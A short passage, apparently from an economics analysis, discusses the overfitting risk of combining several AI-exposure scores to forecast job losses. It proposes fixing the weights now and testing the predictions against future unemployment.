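Combining scores could improve forecasts, but a model with several scores can also fit past data by chance more easily. Its weights might, for example, reflect which occupations lost jobs when the pandemic closed workplaces in 2020. The data also end before ChatGPT's release, so the weights that worked best then may not suit language models. A fairer test would fix the weights now and compare the predictions with unemployment over the next few years.
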